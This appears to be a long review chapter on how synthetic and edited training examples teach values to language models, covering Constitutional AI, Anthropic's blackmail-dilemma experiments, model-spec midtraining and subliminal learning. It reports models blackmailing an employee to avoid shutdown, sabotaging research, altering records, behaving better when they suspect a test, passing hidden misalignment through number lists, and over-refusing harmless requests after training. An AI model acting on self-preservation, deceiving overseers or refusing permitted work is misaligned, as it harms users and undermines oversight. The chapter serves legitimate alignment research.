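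Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, varied seeds on a larger scale for pretraining, using Wikipedia topics with keywords as seeds. GPT-4o wrote 10, 20 or 30 textbook-style passages on each of 100,000 or 300,000 topics, and the researchers trained small models on these passages mixed with real text. To measure variety, they had a language model sort ten passages at a time into groups, then divided the number of groups by the number of passages per group, so five groups of two score 2.5 and two groups of five score 0.4.

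More topics generally meant more varied data and better models. More passages per topic helped at first, but the benefit levelled off or reversed. Some of the larger sets' advantage may come from less repetition. Every set contributed 4.5 billion tokens to training, so training went through the smallest set nearly eight times and the largest about once. Apart from the seeds, asking GPT-4o for several styles and imagined readers also made the data more varied, as did using a stronger generator.

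### Difficulty can survive even when wording does not

Kessler and colleagues examined whether generated questions resemble their seeds in difficulty. They measured the small model's uncertainty about its own answers and scored those answers with a reward model. A single seed's score barely predicted the score of the question made from it, because the teacher might simplify one problem and complicate another. But the median scores of seed sets correlated strongly with those of the sets generated from them. When the researchers chose seeds that the small model found hard, the generated questions were also hard for it.

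With randomly chosen seeds, the model needed 33% to 100% more training data to match the best selection method. The simplest method, choosing the questions where the model was least sure of its own answer, did best overall. *S³-R1* (2026) reports a related result for models trained with reinforcement learning to look up information and answer step by step. Training with randomly chosen, easier seeds became unstable after about 300 steps and produced smaller gains than training with hard ones.

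Editing may therefore have a lasting benefit that comes from the choice of prompts rather than the edited words. An editor works on prompts where the starting model went wrong, and a generator given those prompts will tend to produce more prompts of similar difficulty. Someone writing answers from scratch could get the same benefit by testing the model first and writing only for the prompts it fails.

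Choosing seeds carefully does not always help. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) gave a generator real users' questions and asked for new ones. Grouping similar questions together worked about as well as picking them at random. Both methods did much worse than basing each new question on a web document, which adds material that the seeds do not contain.

Expansion can also narrow the range of the text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports an average diversity score of 89.2 for human-written data and 79.6 for synthetic data, with no significant difference between small and large generators. The human text was also the least predictable for the models to be trained, with a median perplexity of 7.0 for a small Llama model, or a typical token probability of about 0.14. If human seeds are far from the starting model, their expanded versions may be considerably closer, which would shrink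 the gap in distance between edited and from-scratch seeds.

### A test of seed origin

None of these experiments changes how people make the seed answers while keeping the expansion the same, and such a test is hard to find. *SearchInstruct* could support a comparison of seed questions written with and without a model's help, but not of seed answers.

A direct test could start with 100 prompts. A skilled writer answers each one from scratch, then sees the starting model's answer and edits it to the same standard and a similar length. One control set has the model's unedited answers, and another has no answers. The same generator responds to the same 50,000 new prompts four times, each time with a few examples from a different set in its context. The researchers then train the starting model on each of the four resulting datasets, and also directly on the edited and from-scratch seeds.

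They could then calculate how much of the original difference is left. In the invented 40-token answers used earlier, the edited and from-scratch versions differed by 1.21 in average log probability per token. If the expanded answers averaged −0.60 and −0.66, the difference would be 0.06, or about 5% of the original. The same calculation works for answer length, use of the first person or success at the intended lesson.

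The researchers should run the test with both the starting model and a stronger teacher as the generator, since each would pull the answers towards its own style. They would also need several writers, because if there were only one, a habit of theirs that the generator copied could look like an effect of editing.

The result would probably depend on how unusual the lesson is. A strong assistant can already hedge a forecast with almost no examples, so either kind of seed should produce similar data. The seeds matter more when they show something the assistant would not do unprompted. When Solaiman and Dennison's writer added the domestic violence hotline, the answer became an example of looking for danger behind an ordinary request. A generator could apply that idea to new prompts without keeping any of the writer's sentences.

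## Teaching values: selected, steered, rewritten and newly written examples

Developers who want to teach values tend to start from a written description of how the model should behave, because a program can't check whether an answer is honest or kind the way it can check a word limit or a sum. They can select the model's own answers that fit the description, steer the model towards the description as it writes, have the model rewrite its answers, or generate new texts about the values.

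### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method of this kind from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers began with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then told the model to point out anything harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advised strongly against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

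These instructions came from a "constitution" of 16 principles, with one chosen at random for each revision. The model revised its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest. Bai and colleagues then used SFT to train a pretrained model on all the revisions. They added the helpful assistant's unrevised answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay helpful.

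The revisions are closer to rewritten examples than to edited ones. In the wifi exchange, the original and revised answers share little except the neighbour and the wifi. The revisions start from a model's output but are meant to fit a written ideal. The seed examples were a few worked critiques and revisions, which the researchers put in the prompt because the model sometimes confused the two steps. They showed how to correct an answer, so the method expanded a set of corrections rather than a set of finished answers.

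Crowdworkers found the trained model more harmless than the helpful assistant, but less harmless than an assistant trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either assistant. Each further revision raised the answers' harmlessness scores and lowered their helpfulness scores, as measured by scoring models. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions without them.

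A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a model judging pairs of answers by the principles. This made the assistant considerably less harmful, but too much of this training led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to hostile prompts.

### Selecting the model's own good behaviour

A model that acts through tools can do harm even when nobody asks it to. In simulations for Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, models from several developers had jobs and goals of their own. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email reads that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of later work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The original study found no evidence of such behaviour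 in real use.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical post behind that summary, traces the problem mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools. The post suggests that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on its pretraining, which included many stories about badly behaved AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly disputes the assumption that pretraining leaves a neutral model for later training to shape.

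The researchers first tried training on the model's own good behaviour. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, sampled the model's responses and used a judge model to keep only those that showed good behaviour. SFT on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate from 22% to 15% across three staged dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well.

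This improvement is surprisingly small, since every example showed the right decision in a situation much like the tests. The examples may have been too close to what the model already did. By the argument in *RL's Razor*, a model's own good answers are the nearest well-behaved target for training. If the model also misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, the KL divergence from the starting model to that target is only −ln 0.78, or about 0.25. Text this close to the model's own should help it keep its old skills, but the model had little to learn from it.

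In one unsteered response, for example, the model is assessing damage to a fishing boat, and staff emails suggest sabotaging a rival system called NeptunAI. Most of the published extract is about the rival's failings and the model's own goals, and the model rejects sabotage in one sentence near the end. SFT on that response reinforces the long argument about why the rival is dangerous as well as the rejection.

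Selection may work better when it continues throughout training, as it does in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and reported improvements on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the training domains.

### Steering the answers before they are written

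Kutasov and colleagues then changed how the model wrote its responses by adding a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), which they removed before training. The best prompt told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told the model to object openly to rules it thought were unjust but leave the decision to people. They again kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these cut misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

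Anthropic's summary describes these responses as rewritten, but according to the technical post, the model wrote them from scratch under the system prompt. Other researchers call this technique context distillation.

The gradient formula for SFT shows what the model learns from such answers. Let s be the system prompt. The answers come from P(y | s, x), but training raises P(y | x). Before any filtering, the average gradient on token k at position t is

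P(k | x, y_<t) − P(k | s, x, y_<t)

Suppose a system prompt about honesty raises the probability of opening the Lisbon answer with "Probably" from 2% to 60%. The average gradient on that token is 0.02 − 0.60 = −0.58, which pushes the model strongly towards it. Words whose probability the system prompt doesn't change have an average gradient of zero. Training on steered answers therefore resembles training on edited ones, except that the changes can occur anywhere in the answer.

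In one steered response, the model considers falsifying performance data that would make it look worse than a rival. It lists its obligations, observes that the comparison is unfair and decides to object through proper channels. It also describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception", which is almost the wording of the system prompt. Removing the system prompt before training leaves copied phrases in the answers, so some of what the model learned may be the prompt's vocabulary.

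During training, the researchers also placed a system prompt before well-behaved responses, telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. They report that this reduced misconduct further. This is probably because good behaviour is less likely after such an instruction, so the same response gives a larger gradient.

### The difficult-advice dataset

A model trained on scenarios similar to the tests can learn to pass them without behaving better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations less similar to the training scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

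Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. It has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft a prompt for each scenario.
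4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by cutting background that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Have Claude answer under a system prompt that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Have a new instance of Claude read the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automatic defence may affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, set after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a number, since it doesn't know the grid and the people responsible should decide. It suggests automating only small, reversible measures, speeding up human approval, and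 finding out why the earlier failure happened.

The table shows misconduct in the staged dilemmas after SFT on each kind of answer.

| Training answers | Training prompts | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Selected for good conduct | Staged dilemmas | 15% |
| Steered and selected | Staged dilemmas | about 3% |
| Steered and selected, larger set | Staged dilemmas | about 1% |
| Steered, without the final rewrite | Requests for advice | 19% |
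| Steered, then rewritten | Requests for advice | about 1% |

The complete advice dataset had only 3 million tokens, about 1/28 the size of the larger set of dilemmas. The model trained on it also did best on an automated test for misconduct across a wider range of situations. This is the most impressive result in the post, because nothing in the training data showed an AI using tools or protecting itself. Leaving out step 4, which improves the prompts, raised misconduct only to 2%, within the margin of error.

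The final rewrite accounted for almost all of the difference. Steering alone was enough when the training prompts resembled the tests, but it barely helped when the training prompts were requests for advice. The comparison is not exact, because the two sets differed in size and used different system prompts. Kutasov and colleagues do not report rewriting the answers to the staged dilemmas. Doing so would show whether the rewrite helps in general or only when the model has to apply what it learned to a different kind of situation.

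### Origin, content and quality

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when the assistant explains why an action is right. They mean an explanation in the reply the user sees, since they had turned off the model's separate thinking text. Their results fit this conclusion but do not show that the explanations caused the improvement. The rewrite in step 6 could have added explanations, changed the advice, removed mistakes or made the answer more thorough, and any of these might have improved the training data.

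Something about reviewing a finished answer seems to have contributed to the improvement from 19% to 1%, which fits Lambert's remark about judging and writing. A stronger author can't explain the improvement, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both versions. Access to the constitution is also a less likely explanation, because the system prompt in the earlier step already included a relevant part of it.

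The experiment provides little evidence about how an answer's distance from the starting model affects learning. All the answers came from Claude, so even the rewritten ones may have been fairly probable under the starting model, but the researchers do not report those probabilities. The results for the selected answers show that closeness to the model isn't enough to teach good conduct, but not whether it helps once an answer contains the right lesson.

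A more informative test would compare three versions of the advice. In the first, an editor would add only the missing reasons to the unrewritten advice, following the minimal edits of Yakovleva and colleagues. In the second, Claude would write a complete answer from a list of the same reasons, without seeing the unrewritten advice. The third would be the rewritten advice with its reasons deleted. If the first two versions did equally well and the third did badly, the reasons would matter more than the origin of the text.

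Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, separated the effect of the data's content from the effect of how it was produced. They had Claude Opus 5 generate two sets of about 18,000 documents each, all advice conversations or stories, with one set based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work, which had no moral content. The two pipelines were otherwise nearly identical, and both regenerated each answer with the relevant section of the source document in view. The researchers then trained adapters, small sets of parameters that modify an otherwise unchanged model, on each set.

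The constitution adapters almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information when Qwen3.5-4B faced staged dilemmas, but the handbook adapters made the same model easier to trick into harmful answers. Careful, well-written advice was therefore not enough, and its values also mattered. The examples did not have to come from the starting model, since Claude had written the text for a Qwen model. Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare them with answers that Qwen had written or revised, which might have worked better or worse.

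The version that Lowet and Kurzeja recommend, which subtracts the effect of the handbook adapter from that of the constitution adapter, reduced helpfulness. At its normal strength, it increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. It also lowered scores in coding and tool use, although knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed. Effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

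### Documents and stories written from scratch

Kutasov and colleagues also taught values with texts that contain none of the starting model's answers. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Their documents discussed Claude's constitution or told stories about AIs that behaved well.

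To keep the documents varied, they had Claude list about a hundred document types, divide them into several thousand subtypes and write several documents for each. A new instance of Claude then reviewed and rewrote every document, and a scoring step removed those that did not fit the constitution. The instructions allowed critical and neutral opinions of the constitution but prohibited invented facts about the outside world. The instructions also listed surnames to avoid, including Chen and Smith, because models use them so often.

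A large collection of documents emphasizing positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Another mixture of more than 300 million tokens reduced it from over 60% to 25%. These figures are not comparable with the 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, because they cover only blackmail and come from base models that had received only the documents and some general chat training. Still, the documents contained about a hundred times as much text as the advice dataset, and the models trained on them still blackmailed at a substantial rate.

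The stories did not need to resemble the tests. In one experiment, many of the roughly 12,000 stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining how the AI set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Adding the stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. A story can show what a character considers before acting, which a chat answer rarely does. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have the same effect.

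They also compared documents with chats that contained the same information. Claude wrote a question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document served as the answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on the chats, and made up less about it. The advantage was small on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models learn most facts from documents in pretraining and learn from chats mainly how to use what they know. If so, chat answers written from scratch are a poor way to introduce new information about the values a model should hold.

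Across Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models with more knowledge of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorize it. But the models gave different answers when asked about their own beliefs than when asked about Claude's, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Model Spec Midtraining

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train a base model on documents about a model spec, which, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. They then fine-tune it on ordinary chat conversations that follow the spec. The documents are supposed to determine what the model learns from the conversations.

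They showed this with opinions about cheese. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B received documents that justified the same preferences. The first copy's documents appealed to affordability and the second's to American culture. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred cheeses such as cream cheese to others such as Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. If this holds generally, the same seed answers can teach different values depending on the documents a model received earlier.

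Li and colleagues also tested the method on staged dilemmas in which the model might be replaced. Their spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas of impermanence. The conversations were single exchanges without tools. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues later tested the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table gives misconduct rates in percent.

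| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retest | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the spec | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then the same kind of conversations | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The retest largely confirms the original results. The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3 the conversations alone removed most of the misconduct. When trained on the documents first, Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as much conversation data to reach the same result. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3's misconduct fell close to zero with or without the documents.

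The cheese experiment was less reliable. Baines and colleagues repeated it on six models and tested whether documents and conversations together had a larger effect than expected from their separate effects. Six of the 12 comparisons clearly showed this, one was marginal and five did not show it. In several models, the documents changed the relevant preference about as much without the cheese conversations. Documents can evidently teach a value directly, but they do not always determine how a model generalizes from later examples.

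### Reasons and rules

Li and colleagues tested whether a spec that explains its rules works better than one that only lists them. They compared three specs that shared the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many narrower rules. Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, so some of the benefit of the explanations may have come from extra detail.

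The explanations had a clearer advantage against one kind of bad reasoning, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this occurred in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. The rates for Qwen3 were 6%, 2% and zero.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from reasons. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on documents about a constitution. Next, they generated answers from the model with the constitution in its prompt, kept those that agreed with the constitution, and trained the model on them with SFT. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model judge rewarded answers that fit the constitution.

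The constitution had three versions with the same five rules. The first gave no reasons for them, the second told the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from American interests. The models learned some arbitrary preferences, choosing the listed cheeses and American companies nearly every time. But in staged dilemmas, models trained on the first two versions did harm somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and models trained on the third did harm about as often as the original. The version made little difference on other tests of misconduct and honesty. When later reinforcement learning rewarded breaking the rules, all the models learned to break them.

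These experiments tested very different reasons. Li and colleagues explained how self-preservation can lead to bad judgement, which is directly relevant to a model facing replacement. One of the reasons in Khursheed and colleagues' third version was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting its models. A model could accept this and still learn very little about blackmail. The results are compatible if an explanation helps only when it applies to the new situation, but neither experiment varied the relevance of the reasons while keeping everything else the same.

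### A few examples against many documents

Baines and colleagues also tested the effect of conflicting examples by replacing some of the conversations for Qwen2.5-32B with answers that went against the spec. With 2% replaced, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. With 20% replaced, it reached 67%, the same rate as before any training on the spec. The model trained on the documents still did better at every proportion than the one that was not, but it was much less resistant to the conflicting answers than Li and colleagues had reported.

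Their own experiment used a fictional shipping office, where a model assigns crews to trading runs. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who followed a fairness charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

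This is a serious warning for anyone using seed examples to teach values. In a set of 50 seeds, 2% is one example. One mistaken edit would probably do less damage than 164 consistent ones, but small faults matter more if a generator copies them into a large dataset. Asking the model about its values might not reveal the problem, since its choices can differ from what it says.

The documents also worked better when they contained examples. Fine-tuning in the shipping experiment demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The larger of two models followed the other two clauses 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and 19% without that training. For the smaller model, the rates were 37% and 26%. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. Some of the apparent learning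 from principles therefore came from demonstrations in the documents.

The evidence is mixed on whether such effects survive later training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tended to disappear when models trained on reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they acknowledge that the public methods they used are probably worse than AI companies' own.

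### Staged dilemmas as a measure of values

Most of these results depend on a small group of simulated scenarios. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its blackmail test, so researchers can no longer use it to compare ways of writing examples. In the original simulations, models misbehaved less when they stated that they were being tested, so a low rate of misbehavior may partly reflect recognition of the test.

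Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models, and their methods may depend on details specific to Anthropic's training. They do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. They also cannot fully explain why models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats.

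Their tests cover only some of the ways a model can misbehave. In later simulations of realistic work, Anthropic researchers found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf.

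## Traits that examples carry over from their authors

Anthropic's first attempt to train a model not to blackmail used a judge model to select well-behaved answers. A judge can assess only what is visible in an answer, but a model trained on that answer can also pick up traits of its author that no reader would find in the text. Edited answers and answers written from scratch may therefore pass on different traits, even if they teach the intended lesson equally well.

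### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711", and a program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student starts as the same model without the system prompt and is then trained with SFT on the remaining replies.

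A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers owls often comes to prefer owls too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in the original experiment named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers also passed on preferences through code and written-out mathematical reasoning. Teachers that had learned to be broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

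Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student model that start from the same weights. As *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) summarizes it, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss.

A simplified version shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, and suppose the teacher has taken a small training step d = −ε∇L(θ₀) to lower a loss L, which falls as the model comes to prefer owls. Let J describe how the outputs on the student's training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those prompts differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, that step is ηJᵀJd, and it changes L by about

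∇L(θ₀) · ηJᵀJd = −(η/ε) × ‖Jd‖²

This is never positive, so imitating the teacher on number lists can move the student toward preferring owls or leave its preference unchanged, but cannot move it away from owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the sign could be positive or negative.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. It also doesn't strictly cover a teacher whose trait comes only from a system prompt, since the prompt doesn't change the weights. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to produce the same shift by itself. Preferences for animals whose vectors could not steer the model, such as raccoons and frogs, did not pass to students either. A vector from one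 model also predicted another model's text less reliably, which would explain why traits pass less easily between different models.

Kutasov and colleagues' steered answers came from the same arrangement, except that their system prompts were relevant to the behaviour they wanted to teach.

### Replications and limits

Subliminal learning is real, but its effect varies by trait and model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained each student model on 10,000 filtered number lists and compared it with a control student, whose lists came from a model without the system prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 0.06% of the time, while the student whose teacher was prompted to love Trump did so about 78% of the time. But after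 training on lists from teachers prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller overall in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50. After training, only about half of Qwen's replies to the animal questions were valid answers, down from 99%.

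Training settings can determine whether the trait appears. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small adapter, and the adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concluded that the effect depends on this technique. Feng and colleagues dispute that. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. They reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a typical developer would get.

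Penalties for moving far from the starting weights also made the effect stronger in large adapters. Using a small adapter or such a penalty to limit forgetting may therefore make hidden traits easier for a model to pick up.

The number of different examples mattered too. High-rank students picked up less of the preference from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800. Fifty seed answers are probably too few to pass on much in this way, but 50,000 answers that one generator wrote from those seeds may be enough.

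### Ordinary answers and rewrites

Because few developers train assistants on random numbers, Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are much closer to real training data. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt about loving an animal and had it write paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and keyword filters removed any that mentioned the animal. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

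The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, compared with a student trained on neutral paraphrases. The effects for wolves and elephants were under three points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Checking that a rewrite preserves the meaning therefore doesn't catch everything a model might learn from it.

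Abilities can also pass between copies of a model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers got better at counting letters.

In these experiments the teacher and student were the same model. Whether hidden traits also pass between unrelated models is less clear. Cloud and colleagues argued that transfer through numbers needs a shared base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer without one. Other researchers used filtered answers to ordinary instructions to pass on preferences, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, even to a different model. Later investigations found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and models could often identify. The student may therefore have learned the preference in the ordinary way, from clues the filter missed.

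*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) gives the best evidence that an author's disposition can pass to a different model through correct, unremarkable answers. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people for its objectives and the other to avoid such harm. Both versions then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only those that both had answered correctly. They trained three smaller models on one version's answers or the other's, then gave them staged decisions in which an agent could reach its goal only by risking harm to someone.

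Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, avoided the harmful option 52% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 59% and 31%. Results were weaker when a Mistral model was the teacher. The students did not differ consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests, so the teacher passed on a particular disposition rather than a general level of safety.

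Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently. These were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss shrank the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the two Qwen students from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not shrink either gap.

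They also had other models rewrite the answers before training. The table shows by how many percentage points Qwen2.5-7B's rate of avoiding harm changed from its level before training.

| Original author | Rewritten by Ministral-8B | Rewritten by Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen3-32B | −14.5 | +18.6 |
| Harm-accepting version | −27.4 | −15.2 |
| Harm-avoiding version | −10.1 | +11.4 |

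The difference between the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding authors remained after both rewrites. The rewriter also mattered, since the same starting answers moved the student 33 points further towards avoiding harm when Granite rewrote them than when Ministral did. A rewritten example can evidently carry traits from both its original author and its rewriter.

After further training with DPO on general safety data, students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than before, but still less often than students of the unmodified teacher.

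### Traits without the author's words

A teacher model may pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. Tang and Yen also tried on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores text the student writes. Granite, the student, avoided harm 42.5% of the time when the harm-avoiding teacher scored its text and 33.4% of the time when the harm-accepting teacher did.

Choosing among existing answers can have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues studied a method that scores each pair in a preference dataset by how much a system prompt s shifts a model towards the better answer:

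w = log [P(y_w | s, x) / P(y_l | s, x)] − log [P(y_w | x) / P(y_l | x)]

If s expresses a love of owls, DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can make a model fond of owls, even though nobody wrote the answers with owls in mind. The same small Olmo model scored the pairs and was trained on them, so this is again the most favourable case for transfer.

### Changing the teacher

Researchers planted most of these traits deliberately, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that traits which arise naturally may transfer differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined natural traits in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, June 2026), an informal research update with preliminary results.

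The team looked at SFT because of a result in a companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. They applied only the SFT stage to pretrained versions of two Gemini models, which then performed very similarly to the released models on tests of misconduct, refusals and cheating. The team does not claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. One reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, and another asked how much of the behavior came from pretraining rather than SFT.

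The filtering post examines three traits that Gemini showed after SFT. It expressed distress when users kept telling it that it was wrong, it doubted that the year was really 2026, and it blackmailed people in a version of Anthropic's staged dilemma. Removing examples of such behaviour from the SFT data had worked surprisingly poorly, and the researchers list seven possible reasons:

- Mild cases of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalizes from them.
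- The trait passes through unrelated text, as in subliminal learning.
- The model learns from the data that it is Gemini and adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining.
- The model infers from all the answers together what sort of assistant would write them, and that sort of assistant has the trait.
- The training prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining.
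- Certain prompts cause the trait, however good the answers to them are.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

Researchers took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3 and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different answers to them. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's originals, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or came from two other Chinese models, Kimi and GLM. Since the prompts and the starting model stayed the same, most of the difference must have come from which model wrote the answers. The model trained on Olmo's answers also noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often, so a loss of capability alone does not explain why the blackmail did not persist.

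Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts but varied little with the choice of teacher. The researchers suggest that these prompts may contain too little information about how to respond to repeated criticism.

They then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, the group was 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was 540 prompts where an answer involved roleplay. Both traits followed roughly the same pattern:

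| Answers to the small group | Answers to all other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, prompts removed | Gemini's | Yes |

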